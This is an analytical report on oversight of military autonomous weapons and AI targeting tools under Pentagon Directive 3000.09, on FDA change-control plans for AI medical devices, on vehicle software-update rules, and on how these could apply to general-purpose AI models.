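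The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memorandum that bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. (The Pentagon now also uses the name Department of War, and a UAS is an unmanned aircraft system, or drone.) These safety reviews are separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The memorandum does not change the existing rules on when forces may use counter-drone systems.

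Two further provisions push officials to reuse others' work. According to ExecutiveGov, if another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use, test result or safety measure, approvers must use the existing documents to speed up their own decision. The department calls this reciprocity. A central body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, will also keep technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all the services to use.

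Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to give legal support and help coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser instead. Vincent reports no change to the rule on repeat safety reviews.

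### Should one approval count everywhere?

Reciprocity makes sense when two services buy the same thing for the same job. If the Army has thoroughly tested a jammer and the Air Force wants an identical one for an airfield, a second review will mostly repeat the first and occupy specialists who could be examining something new. Meanwhile the airfield has no jammer, and Vincent notes that unauthorised drone flights over American bases have surged. The memorandum tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting along with the risk of using the system. If reviewers count only accidents caused by approved weapons, they will tend to overlook harm that a delayed weapon might have prevented.

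Pooling the evidence could even improve reviews. A hazard that the Navy finds at sea might never show up on an Army range, but the Army could learn about it from a shared store of evidence. The directive's reviewers may not have had one.

A repeat review can find what the first one missed. Suppose a safety board has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking a hazard. If a second board starts from scratch and has the same chance of error, both will overlook it about one time in a hundred. If the second board instead accepts the first board's report, the chance stays at one in ten, and any mistake carries over to every service that relies on the report. Real boards share methods and assumptions, so a second review would help less than this calculation suggests, but it would still help.

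The exception for material changes applies only to a change that creates a new risk, but finding new risks is one of the main purposes of a safety review. Somebody therefore has to predict what the review would find to decide whether to hold it. It is also unclear whether a change that makes a known risk larger counts as creating a new one. Directive 3000.09 is vague about "substantially", but it at least names features that people can compare before testing, such as the target set and the operating environment.

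Accepting another agency's review of a component is riskier than accepting its review of a whole system. A radar and a gun that are each safe alone may be dangerous together, for instance if the radar reports a drone's position half a second late and the gun fires at where the drone used to be. The rule against repeat reviews guards against this because it applies only when the configuration is the same. The broader instruction to use existing documents applies even when another agency has cleared only one part, so approvers will have to notice when the combination is new.

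The memorandum also gives officials more reason to approve requests than to refuse them. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an authority fails to act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. ExecutiveGov describes no equivalent step for an official who approves a system by relying on someone else's review. When testing suggests a low or manageable risk, approvers are to grant interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. A time limit at least leads officials to review the system again, provided they don't simply renew the approval.

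An incident near El Paso in February 2026, months before the memorandum, shows how much can depend on things other than the hardware. *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, reports that border agents used a Pentagon laser at Fort Bliss against metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the shooting with the Federal Aviation Administration, which soon afterwards closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport.

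The column mentions no fault in the laser and does not suggest that anyone improperly reused a safety review. The user was new because Hegseth had approved lending the weapon to the border agency, and the agency had to distinguish drones from balloons close to a civilian airport. Even a sound earlier review of the same laser might have given officials little information about either problem. Under the memorandum, whether a loan like this needed a new safety review would depend on how broadly officials read "use".

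Five federal departments agreed in November 2026 on a joint approach to countering drones that includes a process for evaluating technologies before deployment, according to *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026). That process could let civilian agencies raise local dangers that a military safety file leaves out, if they see the system before it is switched on.

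## How the weapons review has been used, waived and rewritten

The Pentagon created its senior review in 2012, but the public record does not show any weapon going through it. In 2019 a department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been "required to undergo" the review. The Congressional Research Service wrote the same year that no weapon was known to have gone through it, because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

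Officials have been less forthcoming since then. In January 2023 one told civil society groups that the department constantly discussed whether particular weapons needed review, but according to Human Rights Watch, he would not comment on individual systems. More than three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that the department still said little about how it applies the directive.

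A department official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) that a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that a person approves each attack. The Phalanx gun can find and shoot at a missile without that approval, so the claim is either wrong or uses the phrase loosely. The claim also doesn't show whether any weapon has needed the senior review. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, but it also knew of no direct Pentagon denial.

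### Why no weapon had needed the review by 2019

The simplest explanation is that no weapon had required the review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and many defensive ones, and more advanced programmes were still at the research stage. Breaking Defense's examples from 2023 were the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (uncrewed jets) and the Navy's Sea Hunter (an uncrewed ship). If so, the lack of reviews was not a failure of the gate, which was still untested.

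Programmes may also have avoided triggering the review. A manufacturer that wants to escape a long review can have an operator select each target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. The directive has then led engineers to leave the choice of target to a person, an effect that no list of approvals would show. This is less reassuring if the only restriction is in the operating manual, since a crew under pressure could ignore it. A system can also escape proper review when its role changes. Human Rights Watch mentions critics who complained that this happened with early armed drones, because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

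Breaking Defense also raised the possibility that some weapons met the conditions but received waivers. The spokesperson's wording allows for this, because a weapon with a waiver has not been "required" to undergo review. But this is only an inference from the wording, and Breaking Defense named no weapon that had received a waiver.

The department has not disclosed how many weapons it has reviewed since 2019, which ones, whether it refused any, or how many waivers it has granted. Courts clarify vague terms over time by publishing their decisions. Without published decisions, outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon's reviewers interpret "appropriate" judgment or "acceptable" risk, and weapon designers outside the department can't learn from earlier cases.

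### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second most senior civilian, can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver can cover the approval before formal development, the one before fielding, or both. Any official who would normally have to approve the weapon may request a waiver.

Human Rights Watch considers the waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes. It wants the department to limit waivers and be open about its reviews. The objection is strongest for weapons that target people, which the directive allows as long as senior officials approve them. The deputy secretary removes that safeguard by waiving the review.

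But in an emergency, waiting for a full review can do great harm. Suppose an enemy jams every radio link along a front, so that remotely piloted drones crash or drift away. Artillery is killing soldiers every day, and the Army has an experimental drone that can search for the guns without a link. A review lasting several months might lead to more deaths than it prevents. However, a barely tested weapon is most likely to behave unexpectedly in conditions like heavy jamming. A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered one front for a few weeks while the full review continued.

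Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of the review. The requirement is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, one of the annual laws that set U.S. military policy. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

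Earlier acts had already required some disclosure. The act for fiscal 2024 has since required the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The act for fiscal 2025 added a requirement for annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received waivers. Committee members may therefore know much more about the review's use than the public does.

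The Pentagon has 30 days to notify Congress after the deputy secretary grants a waiver, so a weapon could be in combat before Congress hears about it. The Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring one, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. Otherwise, an emergency waiver could last for years without Congress looking at it again.

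Section 1061 also covers only waivers. If a programme concludes that its weapon is exempt, or that a new version still falls within an earlier approval, it doesn't have to notify Congress under this rule. Yet in both cases the weapon goes ahead without a new senior review, just as it would with a waiver.

### Software that is not a weapon

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. These exclusions go further than the exemptions, because a programme with an excluded system has no duties under the directive, not even to test the system or record why it needs no review.

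The Department of Defense's directive would not require senior approval for a program that broke into an enemy's air-defence network and chose by itself which radars to disable. It would normally require that approval for a missile that chose among the same radars. Other rules, such as the law of war, may still apply to the program. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, and Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

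The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters most for general-purpose models. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to read intelligence reports and suggest 50 buildings to strike. An analyst removes four, a commander approves the other 46, and crews fire missiles guided to their coordinates. Each missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, so it is exempt. The directive does not apply to the model because it is not a weapon. No senior official has to review any part of this arrangement, even though the commander considered only buildings the model suggested.

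A change to the model would not trigger a review either, because the "substantially differ" rule compares a new version with the one that officials approved, and here they approved none. The supplier could replace the model with a newer one that ranks buildings quite differently, and the directive would not require anyone to compare the two.

The U.S. military already uses models for some of this work. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the attacks weeks before. But a commander who receives suggestions at that rate has a strong reason to trust them, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard than it appears.

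Early in the same war, an American strike hit a school in Minab. Bloomberg News, in an article carried by NDTV, reported that it killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the building a military facility, apparently because of outdated data. Neither article attributes the choice of target to an AI model. But the strike shows that a person can approve each attack and still kill the wrong people if the information is bad, whether it came from a model or an old file.

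Congress has ordered a separate assessment for AI models that the Pentagon uses. Under section 1533 of the act for fiscal 2026, a team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing them, including a process for approving particular uses. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems might have fewer users. A targeting tool for one headquarters staff could easily fall below the threshold, and it is unclear what assessment it would then get.

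### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the company rejected contract changes that would have removed those safeguards. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

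Bloomberg describes Anthropic's position as both technical and moral. The company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could in principle resolve the technical objection, but the moral one would remain.

The department holds the operator and the chain of command responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool, its official told NOTUS. A military also has a practical reason to resist a supplier's restrictions, because it doesn't want to negotiate in wartime over what it may do with a model it relies on. CSIS argues that the government should own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect it from decisions by a company's chief executive.

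Anthropic's restriction on weapons was stricter than the directive in one respect, because the directive allows fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. But the restriction could not replace a review, since a contract term doesn't involve testing a particular weapon or having officials examine the results. It also apparently allowed the kind of work that Claude reportedly did in Iran, where people still made the final decisions. The best-known argument about AI in weapons was therefore about a use that the directive already covers, while the directive still did not cover models that recommend targets.

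### Treating the targeting software as a weapon

CSIS analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose bringing some of this software under the directive. In practice, people apply the existing definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and munitions, but Bondar and Mande observe that nothing in it requires a weapon to fly or explode. They want the definition to explicitly cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands other weapons.

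In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, it describes people as initiating actions today and envisages AI initiating them later, with humans monitoring. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

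The proposal would have less effect on the software in use now. If a commander approves every target, an operator is still intervening, so even the new definition excludes the model that drew up the list. CSIS also uses broader wording, under which the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would probably include a model that recommends targets. But it might also include software that translates intercepted phone calls or predicts the weather over an airfield, and three senior officials could not review all of it.

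Just Security also finds it unclear where planning agents would fall under the directive. Scale AI, for instance, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems make multi-step plans and offer commanders courses of action. One possible boundary is whether the people approving a suggestion have the time and information to reject it. This would cover the headquarters that approves 46 buildings in an hour, but reviewers would have to study how the staff work as well as what the software does.

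Even with a wider definition, reviewers would have to decide exactly what they were approving. A munition has a body, a sensor and a maximum flight time, but software that commands a force changes whenever somebody replaces its model or connects a new kind of drone. Bondar and Mande want the military to start experimenting with this software in exercises immediately, and to evaluate its behaviour and failures as it gains autonomy.

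### What the government's auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, published a review on 14 October 2026 of how the Pentagon follows its "Responsible AI" principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a total of 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Because the principles apply to AI generally, the review covers some systems that the weapons directive leaves out.

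GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 projects, some of them weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article, gives their answers. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

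Ten projects are too few to support an estimate for all 378, and some were at an early stage, when it may be reasonable not to have settled on a monitoring plan. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Still, an official who knows of no monitoring plan can't be relied on to notice when a system starts to behave differently. The directive makes monitoring a requirement before a weapon is fielded, but the principles for other AI projects come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they were not binding rules.

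According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the office that promotes the principles had only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February 2026. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks it set itself in 2022. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

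### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is meant to speed up the use of AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of the directive after that to keep up with AI's capabilities.

The yearly review is far more frequent than before. Pentagon rules require the department to update or cancel a directive within ten years, and Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, attributed its timing to that rule. Under a yearly cycle, officials could fix gaps such as the uncertain status of planning agents much sooner. They could also loosen the requirements a little each year. The annual review covers only the directive, so a weapon that officials approved in 2027 could remain in service for a decade without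 their reviewing it again.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) feared that a rushed update could weaken the safeguards and lead to accidents that killed American troops or civilians in countries that host them. He asked Hegseth to answer six main questions by 26 June. He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether adversaries might try to provoke accidents to get American forces expelled from allied countries, and how the department would guard against this while moving fast. He also asked what would protect civilians in host nations, whether allies had been briefed, and who was responsible for limiting harm to civilians.

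Two of Gallego's questions went beyond weapons to software that helps people decide what to attack. He was therefore asking for protection against mistakes by systems that the 2023 directive excludes. He told NOTUS in mid-June, before his deadline had passed, that he had not yet heard back.

Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to avoid a weapon that might hit their own troops, but less direct reason to notice errors that harm only people far away. That may be why Horowitz also favoured a law guaranteeing a human role in decisions to use force.

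Congress was considering such a law in the summer of 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by reissuing a directive. Liang reports that the draft would also require a way for operators to intervene in autonomous weapons, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgment. That would extend the directive's standard to planning software, but the draft leaves "appropriate judgment" largely undefined.

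The House committee's version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver, so it's unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review. They would consider putting the directive into law while keeping some power to depart from it, and suggest that a detailed law expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit it. As of July 2026 neither draft had become law, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

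The 90-day deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September 2026, and no reissued text appears to have become public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a version without releasing it. If it did change the directive, the 2024 rule requires it to brief the defence committees within 30 days, so Congress should find out even if the public does not. Meanwhile, Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are working to deadlines for setting it up.

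## How medical-device and vehicle regulators approve changes in advance

Under the Pentagon's rules, the decision on whether a modified weapon needs a new review comes once there is a modification to judge. Medical-device regulators can decide earlier, by approving a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application. Vehicle regulators instead approve the process a manufacturer uses to handle software updates.

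### The legal basis for change plans

In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that helps doctors diagnose disease. It normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which often includes retraining. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median wait of 162 days for devices authorised in 2024. With a wait that long, a company that retrained its software every three months would finish the next version before the FDA had authorised the last one.

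The FDA proposed change plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section exempts a change from needing a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA may also require the maker to notify it or users if the changed device doesn't work as intended.

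The FDA's current guidance on writing these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends including a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's December 2024 edition recommends the same three components and explains each at length.

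### What a plan contains

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. These might improve accuracy through retraining, add compatible equipment, or adapt the device to a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or the software itself will make the changes. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, but it suggests that makers limit how far those updates can go.

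The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect new data, retrain the software, test it, and deliver the update to users for each change. The maker has to keep the test data separate from the training data, because software can score well on images it has already seen and still fail on new ones. The maker also has to set the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

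The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original device. If a maker compared only with the previous version and allowed a loss of up to two percentage points each time, software that originally detected 95% of cases could pass five tests in a row and end up detecting only 85%.

The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests address those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. Two changes that are harmless separately might cause problems together. For instance, one might make the software more sensitive to faint shadows, while the other allows it to accept images from a scanner that produces more of them.

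### What still needs a new application

Before releasing a change under the plan, the maker checks that the plan lists it and that engineers followed the protocol. If both are true, the maker records the change and releases it. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules require a new application for a significant change. A listed change made by a different method probably needs one too. So does a revision of the plan itself, since a company could otherwise authorise any change by adding it to the list.

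The plan can't extend a device beyond its intended use. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded". The maker may then be breaking the law, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or obtain a court order against the company.

Suppose the FDA has authorised software that looks for bleeding in the brain on scans from two makes of scanner, with a plan that lets the company retrain it for two more. On each new make, the software's sensitivity (the share of bleeds it detects) must be at least 92%, and false alarms must not increase. To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must also be above 92%.

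The company retrains the software for the third make and tests it on 400 new scans that show a bleed. The software detects the bleed in 380 of them, or 95%. The lower end of the interval is about 92.4%, so the company can release the update if the false alarms are also acceptable. If the software had detected the same 95% on only 100 scans, the lower end would have been about 89% and the update would have failed.

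If the company retrains the software to detect brain tumours as well, it has to submit a new application, even if the software detects tumours as accurately as bleeding, because the plan covers only bleeding. The FDA gives a similar example of software that checks the placement of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Its plan covers use with new X-ray machines, but the maker has to apply again to add detection of collapsed lungs.

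The company would probably also have to apply again if its plan said that three radiologists would decide which scans showed a bleed and it used only one. The scanner would still be on the list, but the company would not have measured the 95% in the way the FDA approved.

### How companies have used the plans

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 2024 alone, Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two teams covered different periods and counted differently, which may explain some of the gap.

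Information on what the plans allow is less complete. FDA official Jessica Paulsen mentioned a handful of authorised plans in a panel discussion reported by Regulatory Focus, with changes such as use with an additional compatible device or the addition of a human genetic variant. The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, have used their plan to retrain it substantially. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The developers also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

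Dabek and colleagues called the low number of plans a missed opportunity and concluded that there must be barriers nobody has identified yet. One may be that companies don't know far enough ahead what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this problem about a European proposal to introduce similar plans for medical devices. (The EU AI Act already has an exception for changes fixed in advance.) The most innovative products may therefore benefit least from such plans.

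Regulators still favor change plans approved in advance. The FDA refused to exempt software that helps radiologists spot abnormalities from its usual review. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, that decision reaffirmed change plans as the agency's preferred way to handle later modifications. In August 2026, an international forum of device regulators published principles for adopting these plans. The forum limits changes to those within the device's original intended use, Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

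A plan's value depends on the checks that follow an update, and the evidence on those checks is mixed. About 74% of the plans in Dabek and colleagues' study publicly described how the company would notify users of changes. Most of these companies would change the label or instructions, and 30% would write to users directly. A user who learned two years ago how the software behaves might not reread the instructions.

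The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recall events, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that the first review missed some faults. Recalls cover only the faults that have been found, so the total number is unknown.

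Companies may also promote uses that the FDA never reviewed. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which companies advertised almost a fifth of AI devices on the American market as having abilities beyond their authorised uses. A change plan doesn't help with this, since a company can expand its claims without changing the software.

### Software updates in cars

Carmakers face a similar problem because they can now send new software to a car years after selling it. In many countries, an authority approves a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer can then sell cars that match it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extends this system to software updates. It applies to cars, lorries, trailers and agricultural vehicles whose software can be updated, whether over the air or by cable at a garage.

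The manufacturer first needs an approved software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the vehicle type can't be approved without this system, and auditors usually examine it together with the manufacturer's cybersecurity procedures. The manufacturer must also be able to restore the earlier software if an update fails partway through.

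An identifier called the RXSWIN links the software in a car to its approval. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which UN Regulation No. 79 covers. The steering identifier begins with "RX79", and the rest stands for a particular version of the steering software. An inspector can read it from the car, and the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions it refers to.

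The manufacturer has to assess whether each update affects an existing approval. Correcting the spelling of a street name on the navigation screen wouldn't affect the steering approval, but changing how strongly the steering resists the driver at high speed might well affect it. The manufacturer might then need to extend the approval before releasing the update.

The two methods treat important changes differently. A medical-device maker can make an important change without a new application if it is in the plan, because the FDA has already reviewed it. A carmaker can send out updates that nobody foresaw, but only if they don't change the approved characteristics. The carmaker is the first to judge whether its update meets this condition, much as a military service is with a modified weapon, but unlike the service, it needs an audited procedure for doing so.

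### Should the government approve AI models like medicines?

Some politicians and researchers want an agency to approve the most advanced AI models before release, as the FDA does with drugs. Carpenter (2024) calls this approval regulation, in which the government requires a minimum amount of experimental testing and grants a licence based at least partly on the results. The idea also had industry support. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), industry leaders joined regulators in 2023 in calling for stronger standards, and major developers agreed in principle to have certain models tested before release.

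In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), he compared this to drug review, and the White House later appeared to soften its position. The June order set up a voluntary evaluation, and the Cato Institute (2026) notes that the order's text rules out reading it as a licensing system.

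The main advantage of required approval is that the developer must produce evidence while someone else can still stop the release. Under a voluntary evaluation, a company can get a worrying result and release the system anyway. This matters most when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, such as a hospital whose records a criminal encrypts with a model's help. It also matters for open-weight models, which the developer can't recall. Even the Center for Data Innovation, which opposes pre-approval, considers the concern about cyberattacks legitimate. It cites Anthropic's statement that leading systems may now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

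Opponents expect the process to be slow and to favour companies that can afford it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that slow FDA approval has held back promising medicines, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that mainly large companies get through drug approval. The objection about favouring large companies is weaker if the agency reviews only the most capable models, since developing one is already very expensive. The objection about delay is harder to answer. If approval took as long as it does for AI medical devices, a developer with monthly updates would have about five waiting at any time, some of which would probably fix safety problems.

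A licensing agency could also abuse its power. The Cato Institute fears that officials would punish companies they dislike, and considers the danger especially high for a product that can create speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* suggests that requiring approval for such a product might even amount to unconstitutional censorship in advance. An agency could reduce both risks by publishing its tests and pass marks, and by testing for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, instead of judging the opinions in a model's output. But the more strictly it kept to published tests, the less free it would be to respond to dangers they had missed.

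Carpenter identifies problems that would remain even if officials were fair and fast. The product under review is hard to define, and the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them reliable probabilities. Harm from AI may also spread from one person or system to others. A drug trial, by contrast, can count side effects among people who take a fixed dose of a fixed substance. He concludes that a simple copy of the FDA's system would suit these risks badly, though he doesn't rule out approval altogether.

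### Could a general-purpose model have a change plan?

A change plan would partly answer the objection about delay, because a developer could release some updates without waiting for another review. But a plan needs an intended use, a measurable standard of performance, and changes the developer can foresee.

A plan can only allow changes that stay within the product's intended use, so software for detecting bleeding in the brain can't become software for detecting tumours. The developer of a general-purpose model might describe its use as "helping people with written and visual tasks", but almost any new ability would then fall within that use, including some that reviewers would most want to examine.

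The standard of performance is also harder to set. Results on the 400 brain scans help predict how the software will perform on future patients because the scans are a sample of what it will receive. Nobody can draw a similar sample of everything that people will ask of a general-purpose model. For dangerous abilities, the plan would need to set a maximum instead of a minimum, such as a limit on how many security flaws the model can exploit without help. A developer can show that its software detects 95% of bleeds by testing it, but showing that a model can't do something is much harder because the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

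Retraining can also produce abilities that nobody planned. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a company retrains hospital software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the software can now predict the problem before it starts. The company has to apply again before it advertises this ability. In this case, the company noticed the new ability, which was welcome and closely related to the original task. A general-purpose model could gain an ability in a completely different field, and the developer might not think to test for it.

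Some updates still meet the three conditions closely enough. The table applies when the developer controls the model and reviewers have approved a named version of it.

| Update | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the same weights to new computers | Yes | The developer can compare the answers before and after |
| Compressing the weights to make them cheaper to run | Usually | The purpose is to keep behaviour the same, though tests must look for losses in safety |
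| Tightening a filter on dangerous requests | Usually | The developer can measure how many dangerous and harmless requests it blocks |
| Further training on recent news | Sometimes | The topic is foreseeable, but the training may change other behaviour |
| Adding a tool, such as web access | Only for a narrow product | The tool may make many new tasks possible |
| Training the model to work alone for longer | No | The purpose is to create an ability that the reviewers haven't seen |
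| Putting a new model behind an old name | No | Almost everything may have changed |

Plans would suit products built from these models much better. For example, if a hospital uses a fixed version of a model only to book appointments, its plan could allow a newer version that handled 3,000 realistic test requests without a wrong booking. If *n* independent tests produce no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 0.1% in this case. The hospital would also have to test how the new version responds when a patient describes chest pain instead of asking for an appointment, because it might be more likely to give medical advice.

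The vehicle method may be more useful for the models themselves, since it doesn't require anyone to predict the updates. An auditor could approve a developer's procedure for identifying updates that affect an approved characteristic, and those updates would go back to the reviewers. Every version could also carry an identifier that outsiders could check, which would help with names such as "deepseek-chat" that have referred to several different versions. A carmaker can tell which updates need review because other regulations already specify what its steering and brakes must do. Regulators would first have to agree on a similar list of characteristics for AI models, and an ability missing from the list could grow with every update without sending the model back for review.

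## How a general-purpose model's capabilities change after release

Regulators need to know what can change in a general-purpose model before they can decide which changes should send it back for review. After release, people can alter the model's weights, its harness, the computing power it uses for each answer, or the safeguards around it. They can also discover that an unchanged model could already do more than anyone had realised.

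The table applies to a model that runs on the developer's computers. If people download the weights and run them elsewhere, the developer sees none of the changes they make.

| What changes | Example | Cost | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A law firm fine-tunes the model on contracts | Usually small compared with the original training | The training data, because the firm has to use the developer's fine-tuning service |
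| The harness and tools | A customer connects the model to a web browser | Mostly programmers' time | Requests and answers, but not the customer's software |
| Computing per answer | A user lets the model work on a problem for five hours instead of one | The user pays again for every answer | How much each account uses |
| Safeguards | The developer relaxes a filter for security researchers | Little | Everything, because it makes the change |
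| Users' knowledge | Somebody discovers a better way to ask | Almost nothing | At most, a change in the requests |

### Changes to the weights

A developer can replace a model's weights with a new version or fine-tune the existing ones. Either change can affect many abilities at once, and even an update that looks minor can go wrong, as a GPT-4o update did in April 2025.

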